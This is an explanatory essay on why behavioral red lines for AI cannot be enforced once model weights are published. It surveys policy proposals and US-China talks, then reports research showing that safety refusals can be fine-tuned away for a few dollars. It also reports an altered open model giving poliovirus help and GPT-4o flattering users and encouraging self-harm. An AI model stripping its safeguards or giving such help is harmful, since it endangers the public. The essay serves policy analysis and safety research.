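# Why Behavioral Red Lines on AI Systems Cannot Bind Openly Released Models

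## What AI red lines are and what it means to release a model's weights

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that its supporters want never to be crossed, whatever the benefit. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and some officials have proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves without permission, carry out serious cyberattacks or help people make weapons of mass destruction. The proposals mostly require developers, the companies that train AI systems, to ensure and show that their systems do not cross these lines.

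A developer's options for dealing with that depend on how it distributes the system. Some companies run their models on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the model as files that anyone can download, and from then on they can't control who uses it or what users change. The best-known proposals for red lines barely address this difference.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists almost entirely of billions of numbers called weights. The largest models have more than a trillion. To produce a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long fixed series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The program that does this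 arithmetic is short and differs little from one model to the next. The weights hold the model's knowledge and determine how it responds.

Training sets a model's weights automatically. A computer starts with random values, has the model predict the next word of a passage, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. This first stage covers trillions of words and occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. By the end, the weights encode much of what was in the text, including its chemistry, virology and computer code. In a second, much smaller stage, the developer trains the model on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

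Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behavior. As in the original training, each step shows the model an example, measures its error and adjusts the weights. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that new drafts follow the firm's style. A few hundred or a few thousand examples can be enough, because the model already has general knowledge from its expensive initial training. Anyone who can change the weights can use fine-tuning to remove a behavior as well as to add one.

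With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send text to those servers, which run the model and return only its reply. The provider can see what people ask, change the model overnight, close an account or shut down the whole service. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes an example of this control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from the public altogether. The government has since lifted the restriction. A company cannot withdraw a model this way once other people have copies of its weights.

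An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Small models run on a laptop, while large ones need a rack of costly chips, which users can rent by the hour. Either way, the developer does not see the prompts and cannot force an update on anyone. It can take down its own download page, but existing copies keep working. Many users modify the model or build products on it, which makes them downstream developers, and some publish their modified versions. Officials and journalists often call such models "open-source", although strictly that term requires more than the weights, such as the code and information others would need to rebuild the model. MacCarthy and Schonander use the term loosely when they observe that China's models are almost all open-source.

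### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train one group of safeguards into the weights. During the second stage of training, they include dangerous requests, such as how to synthesize a nerve agent, and reward the model for refusing. This adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse requests of that sort, including many whose wording did not appear in training. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry, and no separate mechanism inspects the request. The training leaves that knowledge in place. Developers can also leave certain texts out of the training data at an earlier stage, so that the model learns less that could help someone cause harm.

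The other group of safeguards operates outside the model. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests before they reach the main model, or replies before they reach the user, and blocks what looks dangerous. Account checks control who can use the model. Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5, for example, was still open only to approved US users when MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July 2026. In monitoring, the provider keeps records and looks for patterns across many conversations, such as a customer who has split one dangerous task into twenty harmless-looking ones. These measures back up the model's refusals. Users do find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past a model's training, but on a hosted service the filter may still catch the answer, and the provider can fix the weakness the next day.

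A download contains only what is in the weights. The filter that runs on the provider's servers, the account system and the staff who read the logs all stay with the provider. Developers can publish a filter next to the weights, and some do, but the person who runs the model decides whether to switch it on. Refusals are part of the weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and asks it how to make a nerve agent will often get the same refusal as on a website. But the user can edit the weights, and doing so costs little. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a July 2024 US government report which found that users can modify downloaded models without the developer's knowledge or control, making the original developer's precautions hard to maintain. They call the security of such models "an unsolved technical problem".

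### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The list of red lines that later proposals most often go back to dates from March 2024. Scientists from China and Western countries had met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about catastrophic risks from AI. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed five lines and described the list as open to additions:

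- **Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless humans have expressly approved the step and help to carry it out. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
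- **Cyberattack.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

The second line is about what a system does, while three of the others are about what it should be *able* to do, which can be read in two ways. If a hosted model has the skills to break into a bank but always refuses, it is unable to do so as far as its customers are concerned, but an engineer with access to the weights would say that it still has the ability.

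The scientists also drew up a roadmap for enforcement. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, partly to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the red lines. The roadmap does not mention open-weight models by name, but it is hard to see how governments could stem distribution without some power to stop developers from publishing weights.

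Eighteen months later, in September 2025, two civil society organizations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, has also signed, which suggests that it either sees no conflict between red lines and open release or has not yet had to face one.

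The Call does not specify any red lines, and the organizers leave their definition to scientists and diplomats. They do offer examples, some about how people use AI and others about how AI systems behave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post promoting the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site (the views in it are not the OECD's), uses surveillance to explain the distinction. A red line on use binds people, so nobody may deploy a system to watch a whole city, even if the system is capable of it. A behavioral red line binds the system, so an AI agent must never track the neighbors' movements, even if its owner asks it to for security. Likewise, a system must refuse every request for help with biological weapons, however the user phrases it.

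That post sets a high standard of proof. It says developers should show before deployment that their systems will comply, much as a nuclear plant operator has to show an extremely low probability of failure before starting the plant. It concludes that the developers of today's language models probably cannot do this, in part because of jailbreaks. But it discusses only attacks made through prompts and does not consider someone who holds the weights and retrains the model.

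The Call's examples of behavioral lines restrict different activities. The one on weapons would forbid the *deployment* of systems that facilitate the making of weapons of mass destruction. The one on self-replication covers development as well as deployment. The one on cyberattack would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents" that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Read literally, this is a limit on release, although the Call classes it as a behavioral line.

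The closest things to behavioral red lines now in operation are AI companies' own safety policies, which the organizers cite as a beginning. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Under this wording, a company may keep offering a model with dangerous abilities as long as its safeguards prevent people from using them.

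The campaign's organizers hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a document defining them. By the end of the year, they wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. Even if this plan had succeeded, it would only have started negotiations, well short of the enforceable agreement in the Call's text. Before the Geneva meeting, the organizers reported six workshops in five countries within six months and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. Workshop participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of concern, including weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The organizers did not report that any government had adopted a red line because of the campaign.

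### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement without the United States and China would exclude the countries that produce most of the leading models. Officials from the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but held no more formal talks on the subject for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to open an AI dialogue between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

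That aim concerns who has a model, so publishing the model's weights defeats it at once, whichever country the developer is in. There is little willingness to say so in talks between the US and China. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides could usefully discuss how to make open models more secure, but they advise Washington against pressing China to restrict them, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. In China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as a blanket reason to treat open-source models as a security matter, aisafetychina reported.

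China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that same week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account of the Chinese state broadcaster, suggests how early a stage the dialogue is at. The first item it proposed for November was to settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviors amount to a serious loss of control.

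It is unclear whether the November round took place. On November 17 it was still to come, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what the response to an alert would be. A week later, Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round only as scheduled for November. Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel comes into play after something has gone wrong.

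Trump and Xi met on November 19 in Shenzhen, where the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders had gathered. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation. An enforceable agreement that includes the United States therefore looks out of reach for 2026.

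The closest thing to a red line came out a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This is best treated as one side's version, because People's Daily Online's report on the day of the meeting included Xi's general appeal for human control but no military agreement. President Biden and Xi set a precedent in 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Call's organizers count that as an agreed red line. MacCarthy and Schonander do not consider it a formal agreement, because each government had its own reasons for the policy and neither made it depend on the other.

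Both statements concern what governments do with their own forces. Other lines on use have gone further. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and the European Union's AI Act bans some uses by law. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to identify thresholds of risk that the most advanced AI should not cross without effective mitigation, but governments have not agreed on any of the behavioral lines about weapons, cyberattack or self-replication.

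## The argument that a red line on behavior fails once weights are public

A rule can bind people in the sense that they do wrong if they break it, or in the sense that someone can make sure they follow it. A sign that forbids swimming in a reservoir binds every passer-by in the first sense, but it needs a fence or a guard to bind them in the second.

The claim that behavioral red lines cannot bind open-weight models is about enforcement. Governments can pass laws that apply to these models, and developers already attach conditions to their downloads. Meta's license terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but someone allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case to show how hard it is to enforce license terms once anyone can download the weights.

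Securing compliance with a red line should mean preventing most crossings, detecting the rest and stopping them from happening again. The provider of a hosted model can do this if it is competent and willing. The standard can't be perfect compliance, because people get past the safeguards of hosted models too. If a single jailbreak counted as failure, red lines would not bind any capable model, and open release would make no difference.

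### Four things a red line can govern

"No help with biological weapons" sounds like a single rule, but a legislator could write it in at least four ways.

| What the line governs | The rule, written that way | Who has to comply | When an inspector could find a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's conduct | No company may release a system before showing that it refuses to help with biological weapons | The developer | Before release |
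| The model's behavior | No AI system may help anyone make a biological weapon | Whoever controls the system | In tests, or whenever the system answers such a request |
| The user's act | Nobody may use AI to make a biological weapon | The user | After the act |
| The model's capability | No AI system may have the skills to give substantial help with a biological weapon | The developer | Before release |

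Supporters of red lines often switch, without saying so, from limiting what an AI system does to limiting what a company does. For example, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* words its behavioral line on weapons as a ban on deployment, which is something a company does.

Where governments have acted, they have mostly regulated the user. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laws, bills, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China. They found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 address a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability. Only one of the 127 covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none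 covers offensive cyber capability.

Governments regulate different things even when they worry about the same risk. On loss of control, Schwab and colleagues found that ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans, which is a line on behavior. India's guidelines require a human to approve critical actions, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI bars developers from proceeding in certain circumstances.

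Open release weakens red lines on behavior more than those on use or capability, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals. A rule on use still applies, since someone who builds a weapon with a downloaded model's help commits the same crime as someone who used a model through a website. A rule on capability also holds up fairly well, because removing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge of virology.

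### The argument step by step

1. A behavioral red line covers what the system does in anyone's hands.
2. Safeguards are what keep a capable system from crossing the line.
3. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards cheaply.
4. After release, nobody can monitor, correct or recall every copy.
5. So a developer that releases a model capable of crossing the line cannot keep the line.
6. So the line holds only if developers do not release such a model, or if the model they release lacks the capability.

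The first premise depends on how a red line is defined. It fits the account in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, where behavioral lines hold whatever the user asks. But if the line were defined to cover only the model the developer published, not versions others make from it, the argument would fail at this premise.

The second premise, that safeguards produce compliance, is also partly a matter of definition. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent and has been trained to be generally helpful will explain the method unless something prevents it. If "safeguard" covers any training or filter that prevents it, the premise is almost automatically true for weapons. The premise is less obvious for self-replication, since a model may never copy itself simply because nobody has asked it to, rather than because a safeguard prevents it.

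The third and fourth premises are empirical, and few specialists dispute them for today's models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than thirty countries and international organizations helped to guide, concludes that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models and that nobody can recall weights after release. On the third premise, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

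Whether a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning holds depends on the attacker's resources. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), most research on preventing such fine-tuning assumes an attacker with less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty might be willing to spend more than the original training cost, if it could do so in secret. A safeguard that stops a criminal gang could therefore still be too weak to support an agreement between states.

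Someone can accept both empirical premises and still oppose a ban on open weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models, just as difficult to monitor their use, and impossible for developers to withdraw them. In the same statement, he opposed banning them and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. (Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells access to hosted models, and some critics had accused it of wanting a ban for that reason.) Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His views are consistent with the argument because its sixth step applies only to models that are capable of crossing a line.

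The fifth step, that the developer cannot keep the line, needs an assumption that the list leaves out: someone among the people who hold the weights has to want to cross it. With enough holders that is a safe bet. Suppose a million people have a copy, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of removing the safeguards and asking for help with a weapon. The chance that at least one of them does so is

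1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

With three million holders it rises to 95%. For comparison, Casper and colleagues put monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at over three million, although many of those will be repeat downloads by the same people or automated systems.

A model crosses a red line on behavior as soon as it helps, long before anyone has a weapon. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus in a lab. He added that the aim was a global pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the instructions would have worked, so the episode shows that the model no longer refused, but not how much it could help.

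The argument is weakest between the fifth step, which concerns what the developer can do, and the sixth, which concerns whether the red line holds at all. The sixth follows only if nobody else can enforce the line in the developer's place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining means of checking customers and monitoring use. If they could enforce the line on every copy that matters, the fourth premise would be false in practice and developers could go on releasing capable models. A safeguard that survived tampering would have the same effect by making the third premise false.

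One prominent developer of open-weight models has nevertheless adopted something close to the sixth step as company policy. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a framework that ranks each new model against existing ones, separately for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers. DeepSeek may release a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. One that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines. The company decides what margin is sufficient and can change the policy, but it aims to settle whether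 a model respects a red line before releasing the weights.

### One request to a hosted and a downloaded model

Take a model that knows a good deal of virology and a user who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous.

On a hosted service, the model can refuse a request, and the provider's filter can block what the model doesn't refuse. The provider can also limit help with advanced biology to customers whose identity and employer it has checked.

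A host's ability to check who is asking matters because a red line is hard to define without that information. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council point out that what counts as effective advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might type the same question. The host can look up the account and answer only the researcher. A downloaded model has only the text it is given, and anyone can type that they work on vaccines.

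The downloaded model also refuses at first, but its user can run it without any filter and fine-tune away the refusals, or download a version that someone else has already altered.

If a hosted model helps a user cross a red line, the provider has a record of the exchange and can review the weeks of questions that led up to it, though it might still miss the violation. With a downloaded model, there may be no record outside the user's own computer, and the developer would probably learn of the violation from the police or the news. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such use as beyond the developer's "visibility, influence, or intent".

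The host of a model can close an account within minutes, limit how many requests a suspicious customer can make, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Once someone downloads a copy, only the user can reliably restrict its use or shut it down. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that developers permanently lose the host's options when they release the weights.

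In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have taken back in the same way. OpenAI could publish an improved version, but Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. This is a particular problem for a red line on weapons, because someone who wants a pathogen will keep the old version even though honest users have every reason to install the safer one.

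*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reaches the same result by listing a host's powers, which also include investigating abuse, and observing that the host loses each of them over any copy that someone downloads. A company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights can still enforce a red line on its own website, and most of its users may never use the model anywhere else. But the person the red line is meant to stop can use a downloaded copy instead.

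A host's control is also incomplete. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which MacCarthy notes can also remove safety features. He adds that people can get around a closed model's safeguards by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Both methods require sending large amounts of material through the provider's service, which gives the provider a chance to notice. Someone who stole the weights would not need the service, so the provider would lose that chance. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that stolen weights would carry much the same risks as published ones. Control therefore depends on who holds the weights, whether or not the developer meant to release them.

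Proposals for enforcing behavioral red lines tend to assume that a host runs the model. Russell and the other World Economic Forum contributors want compliance to involve much more than simple output filters. They suggest real-time monitoring, which someone has to operate, and automatic shutdown when a monitor detects a violation. The Global Call's examples include a "termination principle", which would prohibit developing any system that people cannot immediately switch off if they lose control of it. Nobody can switch off every copy of a popular open-weight model, although the owner of a computer can switch off the copy running on it. If "system" means the model wherever it runs, developers have been violating this principle for years.

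### Who crosses the line when a stranger alters the model

The hard case for the argument is a developer who does everything right. Its hypothetical model refuses every request for help with biological weapons, however the user phrases it, which no real model does. The developer publishes the weights, someone in another country fine-tunes the refusals away and posts the result, and a third person uses the altered copy to plan an attack. It is then unclear who has crossed the red line.

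If the line covers only the model as released, nobody has crossed it, because that model still refuses perfectly. The developer can show the regulator flawless test results, and the regulator can confirm them, but the third person still has the instructions. This reading is fair to the developer and easy to test, but it defeats the purpose of the rule.

If the line covers every modified copy, then the altered model has crossed it, and the stranger and the attacker are the obvious people to blame. But the developer is also in breach, even though it made a perfect model and could do nothing after release about what the stranger did. Its only certain way to comply was not to publish the model. The IDAIS statement comes closest to this reading. Its weapons line applies to all AI systems, which includes altered copies. Combined with the burden of proof that the statement places on developers,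 this would oblige the developer to vouch for versions of its model that do not exist yet.

The answer is less clear if the line covers the developer's conduct, because it depends on what the developer had to do. This developer has met any duty to train the model to refuse. But if the duty is to take precautions against foreseeable misuse, the developer could hardly claim that the stranger's work was unforeseeable, since thousands of altered models were already online. It would have to show that the model could do little harm without its refusals, or that removing them was very hard, which is already a condition on release.

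Existing rules do not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues add that, in practice, such a model has often passed through many parties in several countries, any of which could have introduced the harmful behavior.

The argument works only if the red line covers the system in anyone's hands, including altered copies, because its first premise is false on the narrower reading. A critic can reject that premise and say that developers should answer only for what they publish, as we do not usually blame a carmaker when an owner cuts the brake lines. That is a reasonable view of blame, but people propose red lines on biological weapons to prevent epidemics, and for that purpose it does not matter who did the fine-tuning. On the narrower reading, a behavioral line leaves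 altered copies to some other rule.

DeepSeek's framework deals with part of the problem. According to TechNode, when the company tests a model it might release, it must leave out the safeguards of its online service, since downstream users could run the model without them. This is the right test for the model as released. To cover copies that other people have modified, a developer would also have to retrain the model to comply with harmful requests and then measure what it can do.

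### The objection that people break every law

MacCarthy argues that the possibility of removing safeguards from open-weight models is no reason to leave them out, just as the fact that people commit murder does not show that laws against murder fail to bind. Many countries ban guns and are safer for it, despite the long-standing objection that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. Governments also prohibit copyright infringement and child pornography, knowing that some people will ignore the bans.

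MacCarthy is right on that last point, and the six steps do not contradict it. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, so a trained refusal will stop some people who act on impulse. The objection also fully refutes the claim that red lines cannot *apply* to open-weight models.

The comparison with a law against murder is less successful against the claim about securing compliance. Such a law works largely by deterring people. Deterrence can make a user afraid to ask for a pathogen, but it doesn't change what the model will answer. The comparison therefore supports a rule about what users do, which is different from a red line on the model's behavior and has its own enforcement problems.

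One of those problems is detection. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 27 include no way to detect a breach. Such rules depend on ordinary policing, reputational pressure and complaints. These can be enough for theft, because the victim notices and calls the police. When a model on a private computer explains how to culture a dangerous virus, there is no victim yet and nobody to complain.

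Laws also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. A gun ban that prevents nine shootings out of ten is a great success. A red line is supposed to hold without exception, which makes sense for a weapon that could start a pandemic, because the tenth case might kill more people than the other nine would have. For lesser harms, such as most cybercrime, a rule that works nine times out of ten would be well worth having, though it wouldn't be a red line.

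MacCarthy's proposals are in any case closer to the sixth step than the objection suggests. MacCarthy argues that safety reviews will be ineffective without a ban on dangerous models that fail them, and that "some method must be found" to restrict access to such models when their weights are open. MacCarthy would act against the sites that offer the weights and the cloud companies that run them, and thinks bad actors would have to go through one or the other. But they could also use their own machines to run a copy they saved earlier or got from someone else. Bengio and colleagues still think that taking models down from the major platforms is a significant barrier to casual offenders. However, a ban on distributing a model that has failed its safety review is a limit on release, and it does the most good if the review happens before anyone has a copy.

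## Why safeguards can be removed from downloaded models

If removing a model's safeguards cost as much as training a new model, open release would add little danger, because anyone with that much money could train their own. The argument against behavioral red lines therefore depends on removal being cheap enough for people outside the large AI companies.

There is little doubt that users can disable the filters on a downloaded model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the basic difficulties of open-weight models that external safeguards "can be trivially disabled". Trained refusals are a better test of whether safeguards can be removed, because they come with the weights.

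### Why a little further training undoes refusals

A model learns chemistry from trillions of words of text, then learns to refuse harmful requests in a much shorter final stage of training. Refusal training can work without erasing the chemistry, and erasing it would make the model less useful to people such as a medical student asking how nerve agents affect the body, because answering that question requires much of the same knowledge.

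Safety training tends to teach a model to refuse harmful requests without removing the capabilities behind them. Someone who downloads the model can often make those capabilities available again with a little further training, far less than it took to create them.

Fine-tuning works equally well for training a model to refuse harmful requests and for training it to answer them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and whoever holds the weights chooses the examples. The model already has the knowledge, so the examples don't have to teach it any chemistry, only weaken its tendency to refuse. That tendency seems fairly general, so weakening it on some requests also weakens it on others that the examples don't cover.

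Refusals may not have to be this shallow. Researchers have tried to make them harder to train away and to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights altogether. However, most of the evidence on the cost of removing safeguards concerns models with ordinary refusal training.

### Two experiments from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on ten harmful examples each. One was a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, with seven billion weights, and the other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune. The team then gave both models 330 new harmful requests, covering eleven kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5.

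The fine-tuning raised the share of Llama 2's replies that got the most harmful grade from 0.3% to 50%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. With a hundred examples, the shares were 80% for Llama 2 and 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train a model to be safe, far more than this fine-tuning used. Qi and colleagues concluded that such safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

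They also found that people can weaken refusals without meaning to. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on a popular collection of harmless instructions, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A law firm that retrains a model on its old contracts might therefore make it less safe and have no reason to check.

After training on ten examples, half of the small Llama's replies still did not receive the worst grade. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safeguards more completely from the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights and was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They spent less than $200 on producing the training examples and renting a single GPU, a chip used to train and run AI models.

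Lermen and colleagues then put 783 harmful questions to the original model and to their altered version. The original refused 744 and the altered version refused five. A person also read the altered version's replies, in case the software had missed unusually worded refusals. When asked 103 questions about copyright, a subject the training examples had not covered, the altered version refused only about a dozen. Its scores on two standard tests of general ability went from 62% to 63% and from 82% to 83%, so by that measure it was no less capable than the original.

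Neither team checked whether the harmful answers would have worked. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, and Qi and colleagues used a grader that checked for violations of the companies' policies. The experiments show that the safeguard was gone, which is enough to support the claim that removal is cheap. How much harm the model could then do depends on its knowledge, and the models of 2023 had much less knowledge than today's.

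### The cost of removal next to the cost of training

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the first stage of training for the 70-billion-weight model took 1,720,320 GPU-hours. It does not give a price. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the comparison with the $200 that Lermen and colleagues allowed themselves is

1,720,320 × $2 ≈ $3.44 million

$3.44 million ÷ $200 ≈ 17,200

Training the model cost at least 17,000 times as much as removing its safeguards. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, the ratio would be about 8,600. The estimate leaves out Meta's salaries, failed experiments and safety training, which would raise the ratio.

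Most research on resisting harmful fine-tuning limits the attacker to 1% of the computing power originally used to train the model. Even that much would be worth about $34,000 for this model, more than a hundred times what Lermen and colleagues spent.

Removing safeguards has also become faster and cheaper. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), it took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, when removal from a newer Llama of the same size took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The $200 figure is not quite comparable because it included writing the examples. Still, the trend is a problem for a developer that releases a model because removal looks expensive at the time, as the published weights stay the same while the techniques for altering them improve.

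These costs cover only the removal of the safeguards. Running the altered model is a separate expense, since a model of this size is too big for an ordinary laptop. But the original costs the same to run, so hardware costs don't give users a reason to keep the safeguards.

### What changes as models grow

More recent assessments agree with the early experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview, concludes that safeguards on open-weight models can be "quickly and cheaply removed". It adds that within minutes, using dozens of examples, attackers could undo even fine-tuning techniques designed to resist tampering. Bengio and colleagues find removal much easier on open-weight models than on closed ones. Both are expert readings of a body of research and don't estimate the cost of removal for any particular model,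 but neither found a widely used model whose refusals had held, which gives their conclusions some support.

Better training might make a model's refusals last longer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with half a billion to 405 billion weights from two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Before and after removing each model's safeguards, it measured how often the model complied with dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons, and how many multiple-choice questions on related science the model answered correctly. The science questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so even a model with its safeguards intact will answer them.

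The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards made no significant difference to the models' knowledge, which depended on their size. The smallest Llama answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the two measures to estimate how much dangerous help a user could get. A large model that knows 85% of the answers would score 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 if it complied with 5% of requests, and 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81 if it complied with 95%. For a small model that knows 55% of the answers, the score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52. The two models therefore look about equally safe until their safeguards are removed. In the actual results, most of the original models scored below 0.05 at every size,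 while the altered models' scores rose with size, so the gap between original and altered models widened.

This is probably the most important finding for red lines, because a developer could release better and better models, test each one with its refusals intact, and measure almost no change in danger.

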